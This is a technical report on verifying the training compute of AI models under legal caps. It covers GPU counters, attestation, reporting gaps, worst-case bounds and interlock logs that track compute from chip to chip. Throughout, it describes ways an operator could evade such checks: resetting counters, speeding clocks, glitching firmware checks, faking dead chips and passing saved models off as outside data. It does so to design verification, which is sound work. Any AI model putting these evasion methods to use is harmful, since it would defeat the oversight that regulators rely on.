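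They also miss work outside the tensor cores. This is about 0.2% of operations in ordinary training, but an operator could hide more work by moving it to the chip's general-purpose circuits. On an H100, these can do about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations per second, which is 7% of the chip's peak and about a sixth of its throughput at 40% utilisation. The verifier must either have a second counter for those circuits or add the full 7% of peak for every second of the run.

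The last drawback is that the activity figure is an interval report, averaged over at most 30 seconds, so a missed reading is lost for good. The chip already counts active cycles to calculate the average, so a better meter could keep a running total. Multiplying that total by the operations per cycle would give the work done without measuring clock speed. A 64-bit cycle count would take about 320 years to overflow at the H100's clock speed.

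Nvidia does offer a running total for energy. Its documentation page *cuda.bindings.nvml.device_get_total_energy_consumption* describes a function that returns the energy a chip has used, in thousandths of a joule, since its driver last reloaded. The driver is the software through which the host computer controls the chip, so the operator can reset the total without cutting the power. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) found no published accuracy figure for the counter on the A100, the H100's predecessor, and used ±5%, which Nvidia gives for power readings on much older chips. To get an upper bound on operations, the verifier would have to divide the energy by the least energy an operation could take. An operator who found a more efficient way to compute could then exceed the bound.

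The most exact count could come from a log of kernels, the small programs that each carry out one step on the chip, such as a matrix multiplication. The names of Nvidia's fast kernels include the tile sizes. Pedersen and colleagues used these and the matrix sizes to predict the number of operations in each test to within 1,000. For comparison, multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes 137 billion operations. Other kernels' names don't contain enough information for this, and operators can give any name to a kernel they write, so the log would have to identify the code itself.

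Petrie and Aarne estimate that a chip runs about ten kernels a second and that a log would need a kilobyte to describe each one. Over 60 days, the log would grow to 52 gigabytes per chip, or 2.6 million gigabytes for 50,000 chips. It would also reveal a good deal about the model's design, so it makes more sense for a secure processor to read the log on site, add up the operations and send only the total.

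### What the verifier has to trust

These sources are useful only if the operator can't alter them. O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can reset today's performance counters. According to NVIDIA's *Manage Performance Counters Reference*, a machine's administrator, who in a dispute over compute works for the operator, decides who may read them.

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) assume that both the chip and its host computer may be untrustworthy. They use timing and memory measurements that correlate with computing activity. Such measurements could show that a supposedly idle chip is busy, but the correlation is not enough to count its operations.

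The verifier can date a report without trusting the chip's clock by sending the chip a random number and requiring the chip to include it in the signed reply. This proves that the chip signed the reply after receiving the number, so the operator can't pass off an old, lower total as a new one.

The time since start is harder to check because it comes from the chip alone. A fast clock makes the chip appear to have started earlier than it did, which shortens the gap. In the earlier example, a clock running three times too fast would place the 13:00 restart at 11:00 and hide two hours in which the chip could have been working. Comparing two later reports from the same session would reveal a clock that stayed fast, but not one that the operator sped up for only the first hour. O'Gara and colleagues note that an attacker might change a clock's speed through the chip's temperature or power supply,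 so a secure clock would need sensors for both. Baker, Kulp and colleagues also warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) about overclocking, or running the chip faster than its rated speed, which would also make the charge for a gap too low.

The chip's firmware, its built-in software, would read the counter and have the result signed. Once the H100 has checked its firmware at startup, the hardware prevents changes to it until the next reset, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur's *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (2025). The attestation report identifies the driver as well as the firmware, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's chips. But Petrie and Aarne describe attacks that get a false signature past the startup check by disturbing the chip's voltage at the exact moment it checks the signature.

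**The firmware's continuous presence.** An attestation at 10:00 and another at 11:00 don't prove that the approved firmware was running at 10:30. Baker and colleagues list several ways to close this hole:

- A firmware update could make it impossible to turn off the signature check. Manufacturers have tried this before and left flaws that attackers could exploit.
- A hardware counter could record every clock cycle that the chip runs without properly signed firmware.
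- The verifier could send queries at random times and require a fast reply. This may not work at sites that keep their chips off outside networks for security.
- Electricity meters or other sensors outside the chip could confirm that it kept running.
- The verifier could give the chip a password at startup, which the chip would hold in ordinary memory. If the chip can return the password later, it hasn't lost power since.

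The hardware counter suits this calculation best because its reading converts directly into operations. An H100 can perform at most 1.1 × 10¹⁸ tensor-core operations in a trillion unapproved cycles, or about nine minutes, and the verifier can add that number to the bound.

Random queries may not catch a brief firmware swap. If an operator swaps the firmware on one chip for a single hour in 60 days, there is a 37% chance that none of 1,440 random queries falls in that hour. But even doing this on a thousand chips would hide less than 0.01% of the cap, and the operator would almost certainly fail to answer some queries. An unanswered query looks like a network fault, so it starts a gap and doesn't prove cheating.

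Much of this would be unnecessary if the counter were in hardware that no firmware could pause or reset. The operator could then swap the firmware without stopping the count, and the verifier would need approved firmware only when reading the total.

### Chips that die before a last reading

If a chip fails for good and no one can read its permanent storage, the record of its work since its last report is lost, and no restart marks the end of the gap. Suppose a chip dies on day 10 of the 60-day run and the operator can't show that it stopped working. The verifier has to count the other 50 days at the fastest rate, which comes to 8.6 × 10²¹ operations, more than four times what a healthy chip does in the whole run. The verifier can't take the operator's word that the chip died, because an operator could declare a working chip dead and keep using it.

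More frequent reports reduce the number of operations that can go unreported before a chip fails. With hourly reports, the chip may have done up to 7.2 × 10¹⁸ unreported operations before it died, and with reports every minute, up to 1.2 × 10¹⁷. For 50,000 chips over 60 days, reporting every minute takes 4.3 billion messages, compared with 72 million for hourly reports. More frequent reports don't reduce the charge for the time after the chip dies, which is nearly all of the charge in this example.

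A better solution is to store the total on a separate part that can keep working after the chip fails. Petrie and Aarne consider putting their guarantee processor in the network card or the server's management module, both of which would normally survive such a failure. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a battery inside the chip's protective enclosure, so that monitoring continues through restarts and during shipping. Either design could supply a signed final total and keep confirming that the chip was idle until a technician removed it.

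To protect against tampering, some designs that O'Gara and colleagues describe delete the chip's secret keys when a sensor detects interference. If a fault sets off the sensor, the total may survive, but the device can no longer sign it. The verifier would need to have already received a recent reading, or be willing to accept an unsigned one from an inspector.

### What exists today

| Part | Available now | Still a proposal |
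|---|---|---|
| Count of work | Tensor-core activity over 30 seconds or less; energy since the driver last reloaded | A running total of operations that the operator can't reset |
| Restarts | Counters that return to zero | Signed session identifiers and start times; a total in permanent storage |
| Clock | The verifier's own clock | A tamper-resistant clock on the chip |
| Firmware | Signature check at startup; attestation on request | Proof that approved firmware ran without a break |
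| Dead chips | The last report received | A separate, powered record of the total |

Nvidia's attestation is part of *confidential computing*, a mode that protects a customer's data even from the machine's owner. On the H100, Nvidia turns off all performance counters in this mode because an attacker could use them to infer secrets. The mode that gives the best evidence about the firmware therefore gives no count of tensor-core activity.

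Ansari compares three ways to build a proper meter. The first would scatter thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each with an allowance of work that runs down as the chip computes. The second is the separate guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure. The third, and cheapest, is to adapt the existing counters. Ansari considers adapted counters the weakest against a determined cheat, and suggests them for domestic regulation, where companies cooperate, and sealed processors for cases that need more assurance.

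That seems right for the near term, but even adapted counters would need a running total and a session identifier. Petrie and Aarne estimate that meters built into new chips are 3.7 to 7.9 years away, which roughly matches the estimate Ansari cites.

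## Calculating the worst-case total step by step

The verifier now has a list of candidate chips, agreed dates for the run and an incomplete set of signed readings. The remaining work is mostly addition. No published source sets out the whole calculation, so the formulas, the proof and the numerical examples below are original except where the text names a source.

### The procedure

For each chip on the candidate list, the verifier takes four steps:

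1. Draw the run's dates as a line and mark every reading and every restart on it.
2. Strike out any stretch in which the operator has proved that the chip was idle or doing other work. It adds nothing.
3. Find the covered stretches. A stretch is covered if it lies between two readings from the same session, or between a restart and the first reading after it. Add the rise in the counter.
4. Treat everything left as a gap. Multiply its length by γP, the chip's fastest possible rate in any number format, and add the result.

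The worst-case total, U, is the sum over all the chips. Leaving out the amounts added for gaps gives the lower bound, L, provided that the recorded operations all belonged to the run. If a report doesn't say when the chip restarted, the whole period between the last reading before the restart and the new reading counts as a gap in U, and the new reading raises only L.

Step 2 needs evidence, and the simplest is that a chip had no power, since it then couldn't have been training anything. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors could confirm this from a site's power draw, what they know of its own generators, and possibly thermal imaging. To confirm that a chip was doing some other job, a verifier could re-run pieces of that job on computers that both sides trust. If the other job explains only part of the counter's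 rise, the rest stays in U. For example, a chip whose counter rose by 2.0 × 10¹⁸ operations during a job that needed 1.7 × 10¹⁸ could have done the other 0.3 × 10¹⁸ for the run.

### Four chips over ten hours

To keep the numbers small, we define one unit as the work one chip does in an hour at its peak rate, about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations for an H100. A chip running at 40% utilisation for ten hours does 4.0 units. We also assume that the run already uses the chips' fastest number format, so γ = 1 and each hour of gap adds 1.0 unit to the worst-case total.

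Four chips work on the run:

- Chip A reports every hour and records 4.0.
- Chip B also works for all ten hours, but three of its reports go missing along the way. It never restarts, so its running total bridges the missing reports and the verifier still gets 4.0.
- Chip C reports 2.0 at hour 5 and fails half an hour later. It restarts at hour 8 and records another 0.8 by hour 10.
- Chip D joins at hour 6 and records 1.6. The operator proves that it was in storage until then.

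Only chip C has a gap. The verifier knows when C restarted but not when it stopped, so the gap runs from hour 5 to hour 8 and adds 3.0 to the worst-case total. C actually worked for half an hour of that time, and its compute was 0.2.

| Chip | Recorded | Charge for gaps | Total in U | Really done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| B | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| C | 2.8 | 3.0 | 5.8 | 3.0 |
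| D | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| All | 12.4 | 3.0 | 15.4 | 12.6 |

So L is 12.4, U is 15.4, and the true total is 12.6. The true total is close to L because chip C was broken for most of its gap. If C had secretly been working at full capacity for those three hours, the verifier would have received the same readings, but the true total would have been 15.4.

Weaker evidence widens the interval, although the chips do exactly the same work:

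| Evidence | L | U |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 12.4 | 15.4 |
| Interval reports instead of running totals | 11.2 | 17.2 |
| No proof of where D was before hour 6 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Both weaknesses | 11.2 | 23.2 |

With interval reports instead of cumulative counters, B's three missing hours become a gap. The verifier loses 1.2 units of recorded work and must add 3.0 for the gap, so U rises by 1.8. Without proof that D was in storage, the verifier must assume that it ran at full speed for the six hours before its first report, which adds 6.0. The storage record for one chip therefore lowers U by more than three times as much as the cumulative counters do. These proportions are invented, but in general a chip that joins late may have a longer unexplained period before its first report than any fault causes afterwards.

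### Why the true total lies between L and U

Write Rᵢ for the operations that chip *i* recorded during the run and Gᵢ for the total length of its gaps. Then

L = Σ Rᵢ

U = Σ (Rᵢ + γP × Gᵢ),

where the sums run over every chip on the candidate list. If the list includes different models of chip, each has its own γP.

The proof assumes that the counters are sound, meaning that a rise in a chip's counter equals the operations the chip did, and that no chip can exceed γP. It also assumes that the list is sound, meaning that it includes every chip that contributed and that the operator proved each stretch the verifier struck out.

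Each chip on the list did exactly Rᵢ operations for the run in its covered time, none in the time that the verifier struck out, and between zero and γP × Gᵢ in its gaps. Its total contribution therefore lies between Rᵢ and Rᵢ + γP × Gᵢ. Chips that are not on the list contributed nothing, so adding up these limits over the list shows that the true total is at least L and at most U.

The verifier needs more evidence to lower U, because no formula can get a tighter upper bound from the same readings. The true total is U if every chip ran at full speed during its gaps, and L if every chip sat idle during them. It could also be anything in between, and the readings would be the same in every case.

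The two bounds differ by γP times the total gap time, regardless of the chips' utilisation while they were reporting. If an operator raises utilisation from 40% to 50%, each missing hour still adds the same amount to the difference, but that amount is smaller relative to the run's total compute.

**When the assumptions fail.** An unlisted chip can make the true total exceed U, but L still holds. A counter that reads too low can also make the true total exceed U, while one that reads too high can make it fall below L. The verifier can allow for a known error by enlarging the recorded part. If counters may read 2.5% low, the minimum margin suggested by tests of Nvidia's activity counters, the four-chip U rises by about 0.3, to 15.7.

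Hidden chips need a similar allowance. If the search for them could have missed up to H operations, the ceiling is U + H. Baker and colleagues describe a more general version of this problem, where a small violation at declared sites and another at undeclared ones add up to a large violation that neither check would catch. They suggest a stricter limit for each check, such as half the overall limit. Adding H to U serves the same purpose without fixing the split in advance.

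**Readings that straddle the start or end.** When a chip joins or leaves the run between two readings, the amount to put in U is the smaller of the rise in its counter and γP times the part of the interval that falls inside the run. For example, suppose γ = 1 and a chip's counter rises by 0.4 units between its reports at 9:00 and 10:00. If the chip joined the run at 9:20, it could have done up to 0.67 units in the last 40 minutes, so all 0.4 may belong to the run. If it joined at 9:55, no more than 0.08 could.

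For L, the verifier calculates that at most 0.33 of the 0.4 units could have come from the 20 minutes before the chip joined, so at least 0.07 came afterwards.

### What an hour of gap should cost

The calculation counts a gap at γP instead of P because the verifier doesn't know which number format the chip was using during the gap. A chip declared to be doing 16-bit work might have switched to faster 8-bit numbers, and both the European Commission's guidelines and California's law would count the 8-bit work in full.

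*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* uses the same rule for a different problem, which is how much hidden work a chip could fit around its declared work. The calculation values a chip's spare time at the published peak of the format that the hidden work would use. For Nvidia's A100, the published peaks are:

| Format of the declared run | Peak rate P (10¹² operations per second) | γ if hidden work uses 8-bit integers |
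|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, on the general-purpose circuits | 19.5 | 32 |
| TF32, a shortened 32-bit format | 156 | 4 |
| 16-bit | 312 | 2 |
| 8-bit integers | 624 | 1 |

The ratios for 32-bit and TF32 follow from the peak rates. The product γP is 624 × 10¹² operations per second, or about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ an hour, whichever format the run declares, because the format ratio γ only expresses that rate as a multiple of the run's own peak rate. The ratio is largest for a 32-bit run, where one missing hour adds as much to the worst-case total as 32 hours of declared work at full speed.

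The A100 can also multiply 4-bit integers, at twice the 8-bit rate. If the law counts 4-bit operations, the charge doubles again.

If the four-chip run used 16-bit numbers on H100s, γ would be 2, chip C's gap would add 6.0, and U would be 18.4. U would be 23.2 with interval reports and 30.4 without proof of D's storage.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* includes a case that limits hidden work to 16-bit formats, on the grounds that nobody would train a serious model with 8-bit integers. This brings γ down to 1. But the chip could spend the gap generating training text, and trained models are commonly run with 8-bit integers. Models can also be trained in an 8-bit floating-point format, and Baker and colleagues note that such a model gains nothing on an H100 from conversion to integers. Setting γ to 1 is therefore safe only if the verifier can rule out faster formats or the law excludes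 them.

Real programs rarely reach the published peak speed. The A100 that Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested for the power study reached 247 × 10¹² operations per second in 16-bit and 308 × 10¹² in 8-bit, about half the published 8-bit figure. Using the measured 8-bit speed would roughly halve the compute counted for each gap. But the bound would then depend on one team's programs, and an operator with a strong reason to hide work might write faster ones.

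The published peak can be too low if the operator overclocks the chip. The verifier can partly check for this during the time that readings cover. If a counter ever rises by more than γP times the interval between two readings, either the clock is wrong or the chip is faster than its specification, and the verifier should increase the compute it counts for that chip's gaps.

**Assuming a typical utilisation.** To estimate a customer's compute use, Avellar and Grunewald assume a default utilisation where nobody has measured it. A default of 40% would add 1.2 for chip C's gap and give a total of 13.6. That is a good estimate, and closer to the true total than 15.4, but it isn't an upper bound. If C had run at 60% through the gap, the true total would have been 14.2.

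Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, hardware and software. A verifier could assume 90% utilisation during reporting gaps instead of 100%, but this would reduce the compute counted for those gaps by only a tenth, and the bound would fail if somebody found a way to exceed 90%. A much lower figure may still be reasonable when there is evidence that most reporting gaps are accidental.

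**Work proved to have happened during a gap.** Suppose chip B sends only interval reports, and the operator proves by re-running the work that B did 1.2 units of 16-bit training in its three missing hours. This doesn't remove the gap, because B could have done something else as well. The proven work must have taken at least 1.2 hours, which leaves 1.8 hours for other work. With γ = 2, the most that B could have done is

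1.2 + 2 × 1.8 = 4.8,

compared with 6.0 without the proof. With γ = 1, the figure is 1.2 + 1.8 = 3.0, exactly what the verifier would have charged anyway. The proof still raises L by 1.2 in both cases, which helps a verifier who wants to show that the operator broke a limit. It does much less for an operator who wants to show compliance.

### When one gap could belong to several runs

The calculation so far assumes a single run. At a site with several, a chip that stops reporting could have been used for any of them, so the verifier has to add all the compute the chip could have done while not reporting to each run's worst-case total.

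Consider a site where 1,000 chips work on ten runs, 100 chips to each, for ten hours at 40% utilisation. Reports are missing for 10% of the chip-time, but the chips work through the gaps as usual. Each run really uses 400 units and records 360 of them. The gaps add up to 1,000 chip-hours across the site. If any chip could have switched to any run while it wasn't reporting, and γ = 1, the worst-case total for each run is

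360 + 1,000 = 1,360.

The ten worst-case totals add up to 13,600 units, although 1,000 chips can do only 10,000 units in ten hours. Each bound is still correct by itself, because all the missing hours might have gone to any one run. But the runs can't all reach their bounds together, because a chip can't spend the same hour at full speed on two runs.

The operator could have used every missing hour for the first run, so that run's ceiling is 1,360. Dividing the missing hours equally would give each run a ceiling of 460, which the first run could have far exceeded.

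If *m* different runs could have used a gap of length *g*, adding up the separate bounds counts that gap *m* times instead of once. The sum therefore exceeds the site's worst-case total by γP × (*m* − 1) × *g*, summed over the gaps. Here the excess is 9 × 1,000 = 9,000, the difference between 13,600 and the site's total of 4,600.

The shared limit can still reduce the number of possible violations when the separate bounds can't. Suppose the cap is 1,100 units per run. The verifier can't confirm that any of the ten operators' runs complied, since each has a bound of 1,360. But a run would need more than 740 units of unrecorded work to break the cap, and the whole site had room for only 1,000, so at most one of the ten runs can have broken it. The verifier doesn't know which, but it's easier to plan an investigation for one possible violation than for as many as ten.

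The same reasoning applies when two runs are branches of one model and the law counts them together. The bound for the pair is 720 recorded units plus 1,000 for the gaps, or 1,720. Adding the two separate bounds would give 2,720, because it would count the same missing hours twice.

Evidence about which chips could work together also helps tighten the bound. Scher and Thiergart propose grouping chips into pods of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to the outside. A pod could answer users' questions but couldn't efficiently exchange the large updates that joint training with other pods requires. If each of the ten runs had its own pod, and the verifier could rule out contributions from other pods, each run's bound would include only its own 100 hours of gap and come to 460.

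The slow connection has to carry text for a pod to answer questions, so it could also carry text that one pod generates to train a model in another. The pods therefore prevent joint training but don't fully separate the runs under rules that count synthetic data.

### Accounting for a whole site

A verifier can also start with all the compute the site could have used, subtract the uses that the operator has explained and the verifier has checked, and ask whether the remainder is large enough to hide a violation. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. In Scher and Thiergart's version, the operator's main argument is that too few unverified chip-hours remain to hide a violation.

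This method counts leftover capacity once. At the ten-run site, the leftover capacity is 1,000 units, which is less than the cap of 1,100, so no secret eleventh run can have exceeded the cap there in those ten hours. One of the ten declared runs may still have exceeded it, because the leftover capacity could have gone to a run that already had 360 recorded units. A verifier concerned about both possibilities needs the site's leftover capacity and a bound for each run.

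Whole-site accounting can also work without trustworthy counters on the chips. In one of the methods that Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier checks how many operations the declared jobs required and calculates how many chip-hours they explain:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation).

Electricity meters or similar equipment show how many hours the chips were active. Utilisation is again uncertain, and the cautious choice is a high figure. The more efficiently the declared work ran, the fewer hours it needed and the more hours were free for something else. The ten runs required 4,000 units, and the chips were active for 10,000 hours:

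| Assumed utilisation | Hours explained | Hours left over |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10,000 | 0 |
| 50% | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| 100% | 4,000 | 6,000 |

Assuming 40% happens to be right here and clears the site completely, but it would also clear a site that did its declared work at 50% and spent the other 2,000 hours on a secret run. With the safer assumption of 50%, the honest site has 2,000 unexplained hours, twice as many as with on-chip counters that miss a tenth of the time.

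Baker and colleagues recognise that honest operators may fail such a test. They suggest estimating the best utilisation achievable in practice, rather than grossly overestimating it, and having the verifier help operators reach that level, possibly for a fee. They put commonly achieved training utilisation at around 50%. Expecting rival states to tune each other's training software seems optimistic, but a domestic regulator might manage something similar.

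Recomputation also causes difficulty when the verifier compares the operations the hardware executed with those the declared model required. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator who declares a run of 10²⁵ operations when the chips did 1.5 × 10²⁵ because they recomputed intermediate results. The verifier can't tell from the totals alone whether the extra 0.5 × 10²⁵ was recomputation or a secret job.

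Their figure is an illustration. By the rule of thumb for dense transformers, even full recomputation adds only a third to the operation count, so a verifier who accepted that explanation would still have about 0.17 × 10²⁵ operations unexplained.

The strictest option that Baker and colleagues consider is to require hardware and model operations to be equal, which amounts to banning recomputation. They expect this to make training substantially less efficient. It would have little effect on chips that only run finished models, since those don't normally recompute anything. The bound U avoids the problem by counting every operation the hardware executes.

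An operator can also cheat if the verifier infers operations from outside measurements such as power, because the same reading may fit different amounts of work, depending on the type of job. In an example from Baker and colleagues, one server could have done either 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, while another could have done 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator runs the 200-operation job on each server but claims the 100-operation job, which hides half of the 400 operations while still fitting the measurements. To prevent this, the verifier could accept only combinations of claims that use the servers about as productively as possible.

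*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* leaves open how to extend its power-based bound from one chip to a whole facility. The amount of work that could be hidden depends on how the operator spreads the declared work over the chips. The problem is easier for a bound based on capacity alone. If all the chips are the same model and the declared work uses one format, each free hour is worth γP on any chip, so the spread makes no difference. If the chips have different format ratios, the verifier has to assume that the declared work ran on the chips with the lowest ratios, leaving the others free for hidden work.

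### Bounds for missing data in statistics

Statisticians face the same problem in surveys. Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people whether they have a job, and 900 answer, of whom 540 say yes. The share of the whole group with a job could be anywhere from 54%, if none of the other 100 has one, to 64%, if all of them do. Without further assumptions, the data can't narrow that range.

Economists call this *partial identification*, and Charles Manski developed much of the theory from the late 1980s onwards. The range of values that fit the evidence, here the interval from L to U, is called the *identified set*. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* also uses this term for the possible totals of a chip's work. Just as the answer to an unanswered yes-or-no question could be either one, the work done during a gap could be anything from none to work at γP.

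Such an interval is just as wide in proportion to capacity for a larger cluster with the same share of missing time. Likewise, a survey of 10,000 people with the same share of missing answers would still leave a range of ten percentage points, whereas an opinion poll's margin of error shrinks as the sample grows. The interval also gives no reason to favor its midpoint, which for the four chips is 13.9, while the true total was 12.6.

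Survey researchers often fill in missing answers by assuming that people who didn't respond resemble those who did. The equivalent here is assuming that chips ran at the same utilisation during reporting gaps as they did while reporting. This assumption fails when data is missing for a reason connected to its value, which is often the case with chips. A broken chip stops reporting and working at the same time, so using its earlier utilisation overestimates its compute. An operator with something to hide cuts off a chip's reports because the chip is busy, so the same method may underestimate the total.

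## Counting by following data from chip to chip

The worst-case total counts every hour in which a listed chip could have been working, even if its work never reached the model. Petrie and Aarne propose following the data instead. A chip can affect a model only by sending data, such as a block of weights or a batch of training text. If every message carries a record of the computing used to produce it, the record attached to the finished model gives the total, and nobody needs a list of chips in advance.

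The method is one use of *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees* (flexHEG), a proposal for chips that can prove how their owners have used them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the wider plan, in which the devices could also block any operation that would take a run over a compute limit. The counting rules below are Petrie and Aarne's. The worked figures are this report's own except where the text names a source.

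### The four steps

Each chip gets an *interlock*, a trusted device on the only path by which data and instructions can enter or leave the chip. A sealed enclosure protects the chip and the interlock from tampering. The interlock keeps a log with one line for each *source*, meaning one session of one chip. Each line gives the session's identifier and the number of operations the chip has done in that session, taken from whichever counter is available.

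1. The operator turns each chip off and on again, which erases its memory.
2. The interlock creates a new session identifier and sets its count to zero.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock puts its entire log in front of the data.
4. The receiving interlock adds any sources that are missing from its own log. Where both logs list the same source, it keeps the higher count.

The counts in a log add up to the amount of computing that could have influenced the data sent with that log. Without the first step, a chip could carry results from an earlier job into the run with a count of zero.

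Keeping the higher count is correct because a session's count only rises. The higher of two figures is therefore more recent and already includes the lower. Computer scientists have used the same structure since 1988, when Colin Fidge and Friedemann Mattern independently described *vector clocks*, which record whether one event in a network could have influenced another.

Petrie and Aarne show why a single running total, though simpler than a separate line for each chip, gives the wrong count. One chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. The first chip adds this to its own 2,000 and gets 5,000, although the two have done only 3,000 between them. The error grows with each further message, and after a hundred messages the total would be above 10²⁴ even if neither chip did any more work. Keeping the larger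 of the two totals instead of adding them also fails, because two chips that had each done 2,000 operations separately would report 2,000 instead of 4,000. With separate lines, the first chip's log shows 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for the other, however often they exchange data.

### Three chips and a replacement

Chips A, B and C start a run together. Each does 0.4 units an hour, where a unit is again an hour's work at the peak rate, and they swap results at the end of every hour. C sends its last message at hour 5, works for another half hour and dies. A and B carry on. At hour 8, a replacement, D, starts up and receives the current model from A. The finished model leaves chip A at hour 10, after a last exchange. A's log develops like this:

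| Hour | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | – | 6.0 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.0 | – | 8.4 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 10.8 |

D never exchanges a message with C, but D's log has a line for C from the start because A's log had one. If D then receives a delayed message from B that lists A at 2.8, D keeps the 3.2 it already has.

The chips did 11.0 units of work. The count misses 0.2 units from C's last half hour, which were lost when C failed and influenced nothing. The worst-case total would be much higher, at 15.8 units, even if the operator could prove that D had been in storage until hour 8. Without proof that C had stopped, the verifier would have to assume that it ran at full speed for five hours.

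Suppose instead that the operator only made C look dead and ran it at full speed from hour 5. As long as C sends nothing, A's log is still correct without counting that work, because none of it has reached the model. The operator can't use the hidden work without also delivering the record of it. If C sends its results to A at hour 10, C's log arrives with them, C's line in A's log rises from 2.0 to 7.0, and the total becomes 15.8.

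### Work that the log leaves out or counts by mistake

Petrie and Aarne note one exception, which is work towards messages that a chip never sends, such as failed attempts to generate reasoning for a model to learn from. Suppose a hundred chips each spend an hour on a hard mathematics problem and only one finds the answer. That chip sends its solution, and the log records one chip-hour out of a hundred. If the other chips send anything later in the same session, the log records their hours too. But an operator could restart them after every failure so that the log never records those hours.

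This matters wherever discarded samples count toward the legal total, as they do under the European Commission's guidelines. One remedy is to make every interlock sign a final count when its session ends. Petrie and colleagues describe a similar form of compute accounting, in which the devices themselves confirm which chips were idle. A chip that fails before signing would leave a gap, and the verifier would have to add compute to the total to cover it, as before.

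The log can also overcount. Suppose a cluster trains one copy of a model for 0.2 × 10²⁶ operations and then, without restarting, trains a second copy for the same amount. The second copy's log includes the work on the first, because it records everything the chips did in that session. Restarting between the two jobs avoids this. A stray message from a busy cluster would be worse, since it would add the counts of every chip that had influenced it.

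The highest-value rule also never corrects a false high count. If a memory fault changes one chip's count to 10²⁸, the rule spreads that error through the cluster. An interlock could reject any count higher than the chip could have reached since its session began, but it would need a start time for each source.

### How large the log gets

Each line needs 16 bytes for the session identifier and 12 for the count. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a million sources would take about 30 megabytes, which they consider insignificant compared with the gigabytes that chips typically exchange.

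The log for the hypothetical 50,000-chip run would start at about 1.4 megabytes. Each chip restart creates a new source, which adds lines to the log. If the operator restarted every chip after each of a hundred crashes, the log would reach about 140 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate devices could shorten the log by summarising groups of chips. Each group would then have to act as one source with one agreed count, or the double-counting would return.

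A chip often keeps computing while it streams a long message, so the end of the message may depend on work that isn't in the log at the front. Petrie and Aarne propose adding an allowance for this work to the count in advance and halting the message if the chip uses up the allowance. The interlock also holds back incoming data until the message is finished, so that the data can't affect a message whose log doesn't account for it.

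The allowance overstates the total only slightly. Ten milliseconds at an H100's fastest rate is 2 × 10¹³ operations, so even 50,000 chips would add only 10¹⁸, a hundred-millionth of the cap. The error doesn't build up, because each chip's next count replaces the last. Holding back data is a bigger problem, because training software tries to keep chips computing while they communicate. Shorter messages would reduce the wait, but each needs its own copy of the log. With a 1.4-megabyte log, cutting messages to 10 megabytes would increase traffic by 14%.

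### Data from outside

Every training run takes in data that no interlock has logged, such as web pages, books and conversations with users. An operator could hide the results of another run in this data. Petrie and colleagues call this an open problem but think it is likely solvable.

Petrie and Aarne propose an audit as one remedy. The interlock records the amount of incoming data and its hash. An auditor inspects the same data, perhaps by sampling it and checking the sources, and signs a statement that people produced it. Sampling takes little work. If 1% of the documents came from a hidden run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them with 95% probability. The auditor would still have to recognise that document, and text from a good language model can be very hard to tell from human writing. The operator also has to show an outsider its training data, which is often a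 trade secret.

Small amounts of data could enter without an explanation, as long as the log records their total. A trillion-parameter model takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so an allowance of 10 gigabytes would keep it out. But 10 gigabytes holds roughly 2.5 billion tokens of text. If a trillion-parameter model wrote a thousand versions of each passage and the operator kept the best, producing the text would take about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, or 5% of the cap. The allowance therefore has to reflect how much computing could have gone into the data, as well as the data's size.

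Network equipment could provide a more complete record of what came in. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that hashes all traffic between a data center and the outside world. The operator stores the original data, and an auditor can later demand any part of it for checking in a secure facility. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates the upfront cost of tapping these outside connections at under 0.01% of the data center's cost.

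The taps are mainly for stopping the results of secret work from leaving. They can show exactly which file entered and when, but not how much computing went into making it. They would also have to sit between the chips and any storage that holds saved models, because a tap at the edge of the site would miss a model that never left the building.

### Restarts from saved models

Operators reload saved models after crashes, so the count has to carry over when training restarts. Petrie and Aarne suggest that data leaving the system could carry a signed certificate with its full log. An interlock that reloads a saved model could check the certificate and restore the log. Certificates would also solve the earlier problem of counting compute for a model averaged from two copies, provided the copies trained on separate chips after they split. The two copies' logs list the shared sources under the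 same identifiers, so combining the logs counts the shared training only once.

Whether the total includes lost work would depend on how the operator recovers. If the chips lose an hour's progress but keep running, their counts still include that hour. If the operator turns them off and reloads the saved model, the hour disappears from the total. If the law counts repeated steps, the verifier would need to add that work back.

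An operator that wants to escape the count can throw away the certificate and present the saved model as outside data. No honest auditor would certify it as human-made, so Petrie and Aarne offer a second remedy, which is to make the operator wait. The interlock accepts the data only if an auditor or a public blockchain recorded its hash a set time earlier. In their example, the devices halt any run at 10²⁶ operations and outside data must be three months old. Reaching 10²⁷ by restarting from saved models would take ten restarts and at least 30 months. (Strictly, ten runs have nine waits between them, which makes 27 months plus the time spent training.)

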